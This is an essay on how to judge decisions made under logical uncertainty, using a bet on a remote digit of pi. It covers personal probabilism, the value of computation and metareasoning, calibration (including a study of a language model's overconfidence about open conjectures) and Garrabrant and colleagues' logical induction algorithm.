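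People can also learn something they had no prior credence in. Someone may suddenly see that C means "A or B" without ever having considered whether it did. Pettigrew's rule for these cases, superconditioning, works on the weights of the worlds directly. Suppose a person who understands that C means "A or B" has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. Those credences correspond to these weights:

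| World | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. A person who planned to revise their credences in a way that fits no such set of weights would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets made across the two times that together lose money in every one of their personally possible worlds.

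Pettigrew thinks we need both kinds of learning, partly because of an example from the history of physics. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein found that his field equations implied it. That discovery should have made him more confident in the equations. But if he had credences only in the equations and the anomaly, he could only rule out the world in which the equations were true and the anomaly false. He was already certain of the anomaly, so he gave that world no credence, and ruling it out would change nothing. To gain confidence, he needed a separate credence in the claim that the equations imply the anomaly.

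The account covers what should happen once someone has learned a logical fact, but Pettigrew deliberately leaves aside how people reason their way to it.

### Four definitions of what the agent knew

A judge still has to decide what to count as known to the agent. There are at least four options, and the verdict on the bettor who accepted the pi bet and lost depends on which one the judge chooses.

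| What counts as the agent's knowledge | Credence in "odd" | Value of the bet | Verdict on accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything its evidence implies | 0 | −$100 | Mistake |
| Only what it has explicitly derived | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from −$100 to +$150 | None |
| Whatever it could have derived within its budget | 0 if the program would have finished in time, otherwise unsettled | −$100, or unsettled | Mistake, or none |
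| The credences its reasoning had reached by then | One-half | +$25 | Good bet, bad luck |

Counting everything the evidence implies is logical omniscience, and it has the consequences already described.

Counting only explicit derivations avoids blaming the bettor for a calculation nobody had done, but it leaves out the good evidence people often have for mathematical claims they cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, they were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, although he had not proved it. The pi bettor's credence of one-half rests on similar evidence, since nobody has proved that odd and even digits are equally common in pi. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same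 complaint about proposals to relax the laws of probability until someone has proved that one claim implies another. These proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when the bettor has to choose.

Counting whatever the agent could have derived in time seems like a good compromise, though it is hard to say what "could have derived" means. If the program takes ten minutes and the offer stays open for an hour, a bettor who doesn't run it seems to have little excuse, but would have a much better one if the program took a year.

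### The program that prints the right answer

For any digit of pi, one of the ten programs from "print 0" to "print 9" prints the right answer, and the bettor could have run it in well under a second. If "could have computed it" means that some program within the agent's budget gives the answer, then the bettor could have computed this digit and every other digit. The same goes for every yes-or-no question in mathematics, since either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. The budget then makes no difference, and the agent again counts as logically omniscient.

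A program can print an answer without deriving it. Requiring that the agent be able to check the answer does not rule out such programs, because an answer can be easy to check and very hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes to make a 600-digit number, and the bet is on the last digit of the smaller prime. A program with both primes written into it could print them and confirm them by multiplication almost immediately. But the bettor has no way of knowing which program that is, and known factoring methods would take far too long on an ordinary computer.

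"Could have computed it" has to mean that the agent could have used a method it had reason to trust. Someone betting on an unknown digit of pi has no reason to trust a program that just prints 4 over one that just prints 7. The bettor does have reason to trust a standard program for calculating pi, because it works for every position and the bettor can test it against published digits. Similarly, computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the running time grows over a whole family of questions, because any single question has a trivial program that answers it.

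A reliable method is not enough to show that the agent knew the answer. Pettigrew suggests, as one option, that a person has ruled out a world when a reliable process excludes it, where a reliable process is one that tends not to exclude the actual world. But whether "print 4" is reliable depends on which cases the judge chooses to count. It never fails if we count only the one digit that happens to be a 4, and it fails nine times in ten if we count digits in general. Even then, suppose a stranger who has secretly calculated the digit hands the bettor a slip of paper with the right answer. The slip is reliable, but a bettor who knows nothing about the stranger does nothing wrong by ignoring it.

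Counting every result the agent had time to calculate as known can also credit the agent with too much knowledge. Suppose the bettor has an hour and faces ten bets on ten digits, each of which takes an hour to calculate. The bettor could have calculated any one of the digits, so all ten count as known, even though the bettor had time to calculate only one. We would instead have to ask which set of results the agent could have calculated together in the time available.

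With these repairs, the definition covers what the agent could reasonably have found out, which isn't quite the same as what it knew. A physician who leaves a patient's file unopened may be negligent, but it would be odd to say the physician knew what was in it. It seems better to judge the bet by what the bettor had worked out, and to ask separately whether the bettor should have calculated for longer.

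### Using the credences the agent had reached

The remaining definition takes the agent's information to be its evidence and the credences its reasoning had produced by the time it chose. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise by treating a reasoner's credences as market prices that change from day to day. If a claim's price is 50 cents on a given day, the reasoner will buy or sell at that price a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. A theorem prover keeps proving new statements, and the reasoner tries to anticipate them. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can exploit its prices without limit.

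Suppose the price of "the digit is odd" is 50 cents on day 1, and on day 30 the theorem prover proves that the digit is even. The price should fall to almost nothing. Accepting the pi bet was reasonable on day 1 but would be a mistake on day 31. Someone who accepted it on day 1 can therefore have been unlucky, even though the digit never changed.

The weakness of this definition is that an agent may have reached its credences by bad reasoning. A bettor who reasoned badly and reached a 90% credence in "odd" would be making the same mistake as Betty, who gave a fair coin a 90% chance of heads. A judge who uses this definition must therefore also ask whether the credences were reasonable. The definition is still the best of the four, because it gives a number the agent could have acted on and doesn't depend on a calculation nobody had done.

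### Whether the agent must be able to tell what it knew

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that agents don't always know their own credences, even though we may judge them by those credences. A condition is "luminous", in the philosopher Timothy Williamson's term, if an agent can always know about it when it holds. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that our credences, values and options are not luminous. For example, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, and someone who injures his back bending down to pick up $100 was wrong about which options he had.

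They compare two bets. In the first, Jane has a credence of one-half that it will rain. She accepts a bet that wins $2 if it stays dry and loses $1 if it rains. It rains, so she was unlucky. In the second, she is unsure what her own credence in rain is, and gives a probability of one-half to its being one-half. She accepts a bet that wins $2 if her credence is something else and loses $1 if it is one-half. By her own credences, each bet has an expected value of 50 cents. But her credence in rain is in fact one-half, so her state of mind guaranteed that she would lose the second bet.

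Isaacs and Levinstein think this makes the second bet irrational. Good decisions sometimes turn out badly, but in their view a rational decision "cannot have to go badly." They propose a self-confident decision theory, in which the right choice is the one with the highest expected utility given the agent's actual credences, values and options, even if the agent is unsure what these are. Under this theory, Jane should refuse the second bet. They imagine a robot, Hal, whose designer cannot make him certain of his own credences. They think a designer who wants Hal to choose well should still make his choices depend on those credences.

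Another example shows how following ordinary expected utility can lead to a certain loss. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 (high) or 0.4 (low), and she thinks the two equally likely. One ticket costs 25 cents and pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low. Another costs 25 cents and pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. When her credence is high, she values the first ticket at 30 cents and the second at 20, so she buys only the first, which can pay only if her credence is low. When her credence is low, these values are reversed, so she buys only the second, which can pay only if her credence is high. She therefore loses 25 cents whatever her credence and whatever the weather.

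The natural objection is that Jane cannot use advice that depends on something she doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein quote the philosopher Frank Jackson, who argued that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind, which rules out judging actions by what actually has the best results. They accept that their theory can look strange, since under it a self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that her credences are exactly what they are, while expecting to die. But they reply that the ordinary theory is no better a guide for someone unsure of her own credences. Under ordinary decision theory, whether Jane should bet on rain depends on her credence in rain, so if she isn't sure what that credence is, she can't be sure whether to bet.

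Their principle makes it hard to excuse the pi bettor, whose bet also had to lose because the digit is even in every logically possible world. Isaacs and Levinstein compare uncertainty about one's own state to uncertainty about a tautology, because a clever bookmaker can exploit either. We could excuse the pi bettor by counting personally possible worlds instead, but that would seem to excuse Jane too, since she hasn't ruled out the worlds in which her credence isn't one-half. To condemn Jane and excuse the pi bettor, we need another difference between them. One possible difference is that Hal's credences are already in the machine, so its designer can make Hal's choices depend on them, whereas making those choices depend on a remote digit of pi would require building in the calculation.

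Their argument also casts some doubt on Pettigrew's reply to an objection. Personal Probabilism still requires people to be certain of anything true in all their personally possible worlds. A critic may say this asks too much, since people might not realise they have ruled out all the other worlds. Pettigrew answers that people can't rule out a world without realising it. But if we can be mistaken about our own credences, it isn't obvious why we could never be mistaken about what our reasoning has ruled out.

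The pi bet is worth accepting at any credence in "odd" above 40%. A bettor who can't tell whether her credence is 48% or 52% should therefore accept it, and a judge doesn't need to know the exact figure either.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal that real agents can only approach. Pettigrew cites Declan Smithies, who holds that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world. One argument for this view is that we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and that the truth of a tautology is a reason to believe it. On this view, the pi bettor fell short of full rationality, as everyone does, but gets closer to it by learning each new logical truth.

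Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion about ideal agents by a different argument. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power could work out every logical truth without effort, so it ought to be logically omniscient. Gathering evidence about the world would still take effort, so the agent could reasonably be ignorant of how a coin will land. For the rest of us, reasoning takes effort too, and he thinks ignorance is irrational only when removing it would have been worth the effort. His example is a logic student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to decide whether a complicated formula is always true. The student isn't irrational for being unsure at the start, or for growing more confident as each row comes out true.

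The omniscient ideal is hard to use for judging someone who falls short of it, because judging them by how close they come means judging by the result again. Suppose one bettor gives "odd" a credence of one-half and another, for no reason, gives it 0.1. The digit is even, so the second bettor is closer to the omniscient credence of zero and avoids the loss by declining the bet. By this measure, the second bettor is the more rational of the two, but if the digit had been odd, the first would be.

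Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, notes that the ideal of logical omniscience can lead to contradictions when an agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent. Suppose a machine runs a copy of the agent's program to see which of two boxes it will take, and puts $100 in the other one. An omniscient agent would know which box its program takes, and therefore that the money is in the other. But if it always takes the box it knows to contain more money, it takes the other box, which contradicts what it knew about its program. Oesterheld drops the assumption of omniscience and considers agents that face decisions repeatedly and learn which efficiently computable hypotheses to follow.

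A defender of the ideal can answer that falling short of it is often excusable, and that the pi bettor was irrational by the highest standard but not to blame. That may be right, but we then need to know which shortfalls to excuse. Presumably a bettor has a good excuse if the program takes a year and they had a minute to answer, but not if it takes ten minutes and they had an hour.

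## Deciding whether the agent should have calculated longer

A bettor can act well on everything they have worked out and still be at fault for not working out more. Whether they were at fault depends on the value of computation, which is the expected gain from calculating further before acting, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses.

### What it is worth to calculate the digit

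Suppose the offer on the digit of pi stays open while the bettor runs the program, and the program never makes a mistake. The bettor will accept and win $150 if the digit is odd, or decline and lose nothing if it is even. Before running the program, they think odd and even are equally likely, so calculating first is worth 0.5 × $150 + 0.5 × $0 = $75, minus the cost of running the program.

Betting blind is worth $25, so the calculation adds $50 and is worth doing if it costs less than that. If the program takes ten minutes and the bettor values an hour at $30, the cost is $5 and the value of computation is $45. A bettor who has an hour to reply and bets blind anyway gives up $45 in expectation. If calculating the digit costs more than the prize, as in Hacking's example, the bettor should not calculate it.

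The bettor might instead have a quick check that is right 80% of the time, whether the digit is odd or even. To value it, we work through what the bettor would do after each answer:

1. The check reports "odd" half the time and "even" half the time.
2. After "odd", the bettor's credence in "odd" is 0.8. The bet is worth 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $100 = $100, so they accept.
3. After "even", their credence in "odd" is 0.2. The bet is worth 0.2 × $150 − 0.8 × $100 = −$50, so they decline and get nothing.
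4. Before running the check, they can therefore expect 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, less its cost.

Using the check earns $25 more on average than betting without it, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $25. A bettor who uses it will still lose one in five of the bets they accept through bad luck.

Calculation has value only if it might lead the agent to a better choice. A check that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to this bettor. If the result is "even", the bet is worth 0.4 × $150 − 0.6 × $100 = $0, so the bettor does no better by declining than by accepting.

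### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that someone who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by choosing after receiving free information as by choosing at once, and better if the information might change the choice. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, and we can follow it in the pi bet by multiplying each payoff by its probability.

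| | Odd | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $75 | −$50 | $25 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better option in each column | $75 | $0 | $75 |

Someone who chooses now has to pick one row, and the best row totals $25. Someone who learns the digit first can pick the better entry in each column, which totals $75. Picking by column can never give less, because each column's best entry is at least as large as the best row's entry in that column. The same reasoning works for any number of options and possible findings.

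The idea predates Good. Skyrms found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points to a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem doesn't mean that informed choices always turn out better. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, notes that someone can be unlucky and learn something true but misleading. It also rests on several assumptions:

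- The information is free. Neth observes that nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light.
- Getting the information leaves the options as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
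- The agent is certain that it will revise its credences correctly and then choose the best option. Neth argues that this is too much to ask, since even someone who always reasons correctly has no right to be sure of it. Without that certainty, refusing free information can be the rational choice.
- The agent has precise credences and maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. It can also fail under Buchak's risk-weighted theory, and Neth reports that she counts this as a serious cost.

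In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow think the theorem may be false as usually understood. Instead of its advice, they suggest making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that. In the pi bet the two pieces of advice agree, because running the program lets the bettor accept if the digit is odd and decline if it is even.

### When the information comes from one's own reasoning

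Good's original proof covers information from outside, such as the result of an experiment. If we apply it to calculation, logical omniscience is a problem again. A coherent bettor who is certain of arithmetic already gives "odd" a credence of zero, so they would learn nothing from the program, and running it would be worth $0. Running it is worth $50 only if we allow the bettor to be unsure what it will print.

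Skyrms extends the theorem to learning of any kind, including the kind where an agent just thinks until something occurs to them. He requires only condition M, which is roughly that the agent trusts the credences they will end up with. If a bettor supposes that further thought will leave them 80% sure of "odd", then on that supposition they should be 80% sure of it now.

An agent's present credence therefore equals the average of the credences it might reach, each weighted by its probability. After the 80% check, for example, the bettor's credence in "odd" is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the average is 0.5. At a credence of p, the bettor's best option is worth $0 if p is below 0.4 and 250p − 100 dollars above that. The graph of this value is flat until p reaches 0.4, where it bends upwards. When a graph bends only upwards, the average of its values at several points is never less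 than its value at the average point. Here the values at 0.2 and 0.8 average $50, while the value at 0.5 is $25.

Condition M also implies, as Skyrms points out, that calculation can be informative only if the agent is unsure of the result beforehand. It also rules out thinking that the agent expects to make him more confident of an answer whether or not it is true. For example, a gambler who knows that he talks himself into bets may expect an hour's thought to leave him 90% sure of "odd", whatever the digit is. He violates condition M, so the theorem gives him no reason to spend the hour.

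An agent has to stop deliberating at some point, even when more information is free. Skyrms imagines that free information is always available and that the agent can put off its choice for any finite time. At each moment the theorem seems to favour waiting for more, but an agent who always waits never chooses. He concludes that we must assess a whole plan for deliberating, including the chance that it never produces a decision. One remedy is a time limit with a default choice. More thinking can also leave an agent worse off when someone else has predicted what it will do.

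### Thinking against the clock

Most thinking uses time or other resources. In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary expected utility maximisation, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Russell and Subramanian quote this definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and illustrate its importance with a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

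In timed chess, a minute spent on one move isn't available for later ones. Suppose a player estimates that her best move so far gives her a 60% chance of winning and that a sacrifice gives her 55%. Two minutes of analysis would show either that the sacrifice wins 75% of the time, which she thinks is 20% likely, or that it wins only 50%. The analysis improves her choice only in the first case, where it raises her chance of winning by 15 percentage points, so its expected benefit is 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

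She should analyse the sacrifice if losing two minutes will lower her chances later in the game by less than three percentage points. That may well be true with an hour left but not with three minutes left. If the analysis could show at most a 58% chance of winning, it would be a waste of time however quick it was, because she would play the same move anyway.

According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), James Matheson had recognized by 1968 that choosing what to calculate is itself a decision problem. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea in a working Othello program. They treat each step of the search as a decision, like a move on the board. The program repeatedly takes the step with the highest expected net benefit, after accounting for the time it takes. When no step has a positive net benefit, the program stops searching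 and plays the move that looks best. Reasoning about one's own reasoning like this is called metareasoning.

The program values each step of calculation as if it were the last before the move. Russell and Wefald show that this assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions with the same formula, so the difference came from how they searched.

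*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a refined version that estimates the value of examining one position at a time. It won six games and lost two against alpha-beta search looking six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to establish which program is stronger, but the sixty-fold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance. However, these counts leave out the computation used to decide which positions to examine.

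### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

That omitted work seems to lead to an infinite regress. To decide whether to run the program, the bettor has to estimate how long it would take and how much they would gain from it. Making the estimate also takes time, so the bettor should apparently first decide whether to make it, and so on. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources an agent uses to plan its reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem.

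Suppose the bettor in the pi bet thinks the program will cost either $40 or $55 to run, with equal probability. Running it pays $50 and costs $47.50 on average, for an expected gain of $2.50. If the bettor could find out the true cost first, they would run the program only at $40 and gain $10 half the time, or $5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth only $2.50, and a bettor who spends half an hour on it has wasted most of that time. Someone who is already sure that the program costs under $50 has no reason to find out the exact cost.

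But choosing the best series of calculations is often harder than solving the original problem, according to Russell and Subramanian. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) argues that, for planning programs, a near-optimal estimate of the value of thinking requires simulating the agent's thoughts many steps ahead, which is probably infeasible. So an agent can't be at fault merely for failing to optimise its own thinking. It can still do reasonably well in at least three ways.

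The simplest way to decide how long to calculate is a fixed rule, such as never spending more than five minutes on a move. Herbert Simon studied agents that stop at the first option that meets a preset standard. A fixed rule will sometimes stop an agent just before a discovery, which is hard to defend if we look only at that decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose judging the agent's program by how well it does across all the situations it may meet, given the machine it runs on. They call the best such program bounded optimal. The designer still has to think about which rule to use, but only once for many decisions.

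Agents can also learn when to think. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes reasoning as a series of choices in which each calculation changes the agent's beliefs and carries a penalty. An agent can learn a policy for these choices much as it learns to play a game. People seem to do something similar. Russek and colleagues (2025) measured thinking time in more than 12 million online chess games and found that players thought longer in positions where further calculation was more beneficial. The relationship was stronger among better players. This fits with learning from experience, though better players may also have had a better sense of when to think longer from the start.

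The third approach is Russell and Wefald's one-step estimate, which is still used. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a program that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. The program is trained to estimate how much the next refinement would help, and it continues only when that estimate exceeds a set amount.

Giving the pi bettor two independent checks, each right 60% of the time and costing $1, shows where one-step estimates go wrong. One check alone is worth nothing, so a bettor who looks only one step ahead never runs either. But if both checks report "even", the credence in "odd" falls to about 31%, and the bettor does better to decline the bet. Both checks report "even" 26% of the time, and declining then saves about $23 on average, so the two checks together are worth $6 before costs. The bettor needs the second check only if the first reports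 "even", so the average cost is $1.50 and the net gain is $4.50.

Stopping early in that case is a small and understandable error. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defends such shortcuts on practical grounds. The effort needed to choose one calculation perfectly is often enough to run many imperfectly chosen ones, which tend to give better results. A judge should therefore ask whether the agent had a sensible way of deciding when to stop, and not expect it to have stopped at the ideal moment.

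### Four verdicts on the same bet

Suppose now that the digit is even, that the program is the only way to check it, and that the offer stays open long enough to run it. A judge who knows the program's price, and what the bettor believed about it, can tell these cases apart:

| Cost of running the program | What the bettor did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Knew the cost, bet blind, lost $100 | Bad luck |
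| $10 | Knew the cost, bet blind, lost $100 | Too little thought |
| $60 | Knew the cost, ran the program, declined | Too much thought |
| $10 | Expected a cost of $60, bet blind, lost $100 | Misjudged the value of thinking |

The bettor who thought too little gave up $40 in expectation, since running the program was worth $75 − $10 = $65 and betting without running it was worth only $25. Skipping the program would have been just as much of a mistake if the digit had been odd and the bettor had won.

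The bettor who thought too much spent $60 running the program and avoided a $100 loss, ending up $40 better off than if they had simply bet. But running the program had an expected value of $75 − $60 = $15, which is $10 less than betting without it.

In the last case the bettor acted correctly on a false belief, since a $60 program wouldn't have been worth running. How harshly to judge them depends on where the belief came from. They were careless if the right price was on the first page of a manual they hadn't bothered to open, but if a normally reliable supplier had quoted the wrong price, they were unlucky, this time about the cost of calculating.

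### Why a hard calculation looks easy afterwards

A judge who knows that the digit is even will tend to overrate the calculation. Running the program would have saved the bettor $100, so it looks like a bargain even at $70. Had the digit been odd, running it would have changed nothing, because the bettor would have accepted anyway. Beforehand, the calculation was worth $50, the average of $100 and zero. People mostly hold inquiries into bets that lost, so they will usually notice the $100 loss it would have prevented and conclude that the bettor should have thought longer.

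The calculation can also look easier than it was. When a chess player overlooks a strong reply, the spectators see that reply on the board and understand it within seconds. The player may have had thirty legal moves to consider, with thirty replies to each, and no way to tell which of the 900 pairs mattered. Fischhoff's experiments were about historical events, not calculations, but knowing the answer probably distorts estimates of difficulty at least as much.

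To estimate fairly how long the extra calculation would have taken, a judge can time several people of similar skill on the same problem, provided they haven't seen the answer. The judge should also estimate the benefit of calculating longer using only what the agent knew. In Russek and colleagues' chess data, the link between thinking time and the benefit of thinking became stronger when they considered only the information available to the player at the time. Players probably used their time sensibly in some cases where an observer who understands the position better would think they had used it badly.

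## Checking the probabilities an agent gives to mathematical claims

A bettor who gives "odd" a credence of 90%, for no reason, values the pi bet at $125 instead of $25. Running the program first would raise that value to $135 before costs, a gain of only $10, so the bettor would refuse to pay $20 for it. A judge who accepts whatever credences an agent has must excuse both the bet and the failure to calculate, even when the credence is foolish. Hacking's remedy doesn't rule out such credences, so the judge needs some other reason to say that one-half was sensible and 90% was not.

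### Comparing credences with results

The obvious test is calibration. An agent is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities.

Suppose an agent gave a probability of 70% to each of 200 mathematical claims, and mathematicians have since proved or refuted them all. About 140 should be true. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5, so a total of 134 or 147 true claims would be unremarkable. A total of 120 is about three standard deviations too low. If 70% were the right figure, a total that low would occur roughly one time in 600, so it is strong evidence that the agent's probabilities were too high.

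But mathematical claims are often not independent. Suppose the 200 claims form 20 groups of ten, and the claims in each group are all true or all false, depending on a single lemma. The expected number of true claims is still 140, but the standard deviation rises to about 20.5, so a total of 120 is quite ordinary. A judge who ignores the connections between claims will treat one failed lemma as ten independent failures and mistake bad luck for miscalibration.

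*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an advanced AI language model. The model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations, and stated its chance of resolving each one. The stated chances averaged 61.7% over 87 problems, which implies about 54 successes. The model resolved nine, so it was badly overconfident. If the problems were independent, the probability of so few successes would be about 10⁻²⁴. That figure is too low because some of the problems were linked. One argument settled two of them and another settled three. But even if the problems had come in 29 groups of three, with a 62% chance that the model would resolve a whole group and otherwise none of it, the probability of three or fewer successful groups would be less than one in a million.

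These credences were about whether the model would succeed, not whether the conjectures were true, so they matter most for deciding whether to calculate. An agent this overconfident will spend far too long on problems it can't solve. The model's credences still carried some information. If we pick one problem that it solved and one that it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it gave the solved one the higher probability. It could sensibly use such credences to decide which problem to try first, but not to decide whether trying was worth the effort.

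An agent can expect to be calibrated and be wrong, so its probabilities still need to be checked. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a theorem by Dawid that a Bayesian predictor is almost certain, by its own probabilities, to be calibrated. Betty, for example, gives heads a credence of 0.9 on every toss, so she expects about 90% of tosses to land heads.

Calibration puts some pressure on an agent to obey the laws of probability. An agent might give each of the ten digits a 10% chance of appearing at a remote place in pi, but give a 60% chance that the digit there is odd. If the 10% credences are calibrated over 1,000 such places, about 500 of the digits will be odd, while the 60% credence implies about 600. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves more generally that a predictor must satisfy the axioms of probability to be calibrated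 on certain sets of predictions.

### What calibration misses

A well-calibrated agent can still miss an obvious pattern. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats the same six digits forever, and three of them are odd. Someone who gives every digit a 50% chance of being odd is perfectly calibrated over any number of complete repetitions. But if they take our usual bet on the millionth digit and lose, it would be hard to call them unlucky. Dividing 1,000,000 by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, so the millionth digit is the fourth of the six, an 8.

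An agent can also cheat on calibration by adding easy claims and understating its confidence in them. Suppose it gave a probability of 80% to each of 100 claims, and only 60 were true. If it adds 100 claims like "2 + 3 = 5" and gives each of those 80% too, then 160 of its 200 claims are true, which is the 80% that calibration requires.

We can see both problems by using the squared error from the accuracy argument. On the digits of 1/7, a credence of one-half has an error of 0.25 every time, while someone who has noticed the repetition has no error. But the bettor on pi compares just as badly with someone who knew the digit. Comparing errors shows that better credences exist, but not whether the agent should have had them. The two cases differ because a simple rule predicts the digits of 1/7, whereas, as far as anyone knows, only a long calculation predicts a remote digit of pi. So a more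 promising standard is that an agent's credences should leave no pattern that a reasonably quick method could exploit.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made that standard precise. In its theory, described earlier, a reasoner's credences are daily prices and a theorem prover keeps proving new statements.

The reasoner has to write down its probabilities so that someone judging the pi bet can distinguish what it had already concluded from what it could have worked out with more effort. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that a long string of ones, 1 + 1 + … + 1, adds up to an even number. Most people have to count the ones before they know whether the claim is true.

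For example, by day n the theorem prover might have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world still counts as possible on a given day if the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" can't show that it conflicts with the theorems released so far. These worlds play much the same role as Hacking's personally possible ones, and many of them are logically impossible.

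A trader is a program that reads the price history each day and places orders to buy or sell shares. A trader that sells a share receives the price and owes $1 if the claim is true. The theory covers only efficient traders, whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

We value a trader's holdings by adding its cash to what its shares would be worth in each world not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever.

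A trader can also exploit a market when none of the claims traded are ever settled. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two claims that can be neither proved nor refuted individually, although the axioms prove that at least one is true. If the prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every world still possible after that proof. The trader can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same.

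A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit the market at the reasoner's prices. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the Dutch book argument, which the pi bettor failed because a bookmaker who knew one more logical fact could beat them. A reasoner fails the logical induction criterion only if a bookmaker can find bets by an efficient method and keep winning.

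This deals with the program that prints the right answer. One efficient trader has the answer to the pi bet, "the digit is even", written into it. With $5 to risk, it can buy ten shares at 50 cents and gain $5 when the proof arrives. The price of that claim then rises to $1, so the trader can make no more money from it. A longer program could contain the answers for a thousand digits, but no finite program can contain the answers for all of them. A short program can, however, compute every digit of 1/7, so a market that kept pricing claims about those digits at 50 cents would lose money to it without limit.

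### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds one more trader to its list. The list will eventually include every efficient trader, because the algorithm goes through all programs paired with all time limits, and places no order for a program that fails to finish in time.
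2. It gives each trader a budget. If an order could take the trader's losses past the budget in some open world, the algorithm scales the order down. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good strategy needs, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving trader number k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2 in total.
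4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for that day would gain almost nothing, at most $2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever world is the true one.
5. It adopts those prices as the day's credences.

The fourth step is the hard one because the orders and the prices depend on each other. A simple case has one claim, "the digit is odd", and two traders. Trader A buys when the price is below 50 cents and sells when it is above, and trader B does the same at 90 cents. Each orders more shares the further the price is from its threshold, and A has three times B's weight.

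| Price of "odd" | A's weighted order | B's weighted order | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | None | Buy 0.4 | Buy 0.4 |
| 60 cents | Sell 0.3 | Buy 0.3 | None |
| 70 cents | Sell 0.6 | Buy 0.2 | Sell 0.4 |

The algorithm would set the price at 60 cents. If it prices many such digits this way and about half are odd, B loses an average of 10 cents per share it buys. As B's budget runs out, its orders shrink and the price moves back towards 50 cents.

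Traders' orders have to change gradually as prices change, because otherwise there may be no stable price. For example, suppose a claim is true only if its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys a full share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. No price is stable, because the trader is always either buying or selling. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither. When there are many claims, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that a suitable set of prices exists. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying one list of prices after another.

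A short proof shows that no efficient trader can exploit this market. The combined trader gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. It contains a fixed fraction of each efficient trader, and the rest of it can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader's gains had no limit, the combined trader's gains would have no limit either, which contradicts the $1 limit.

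### What the prices come to reflect

The first result is that each claim's price eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents a cycle with less than 40 cents at risk. In the limit the prices are also coherent, so every provable claim is priced at $1, and no claim is priced higher than a claim it implies.

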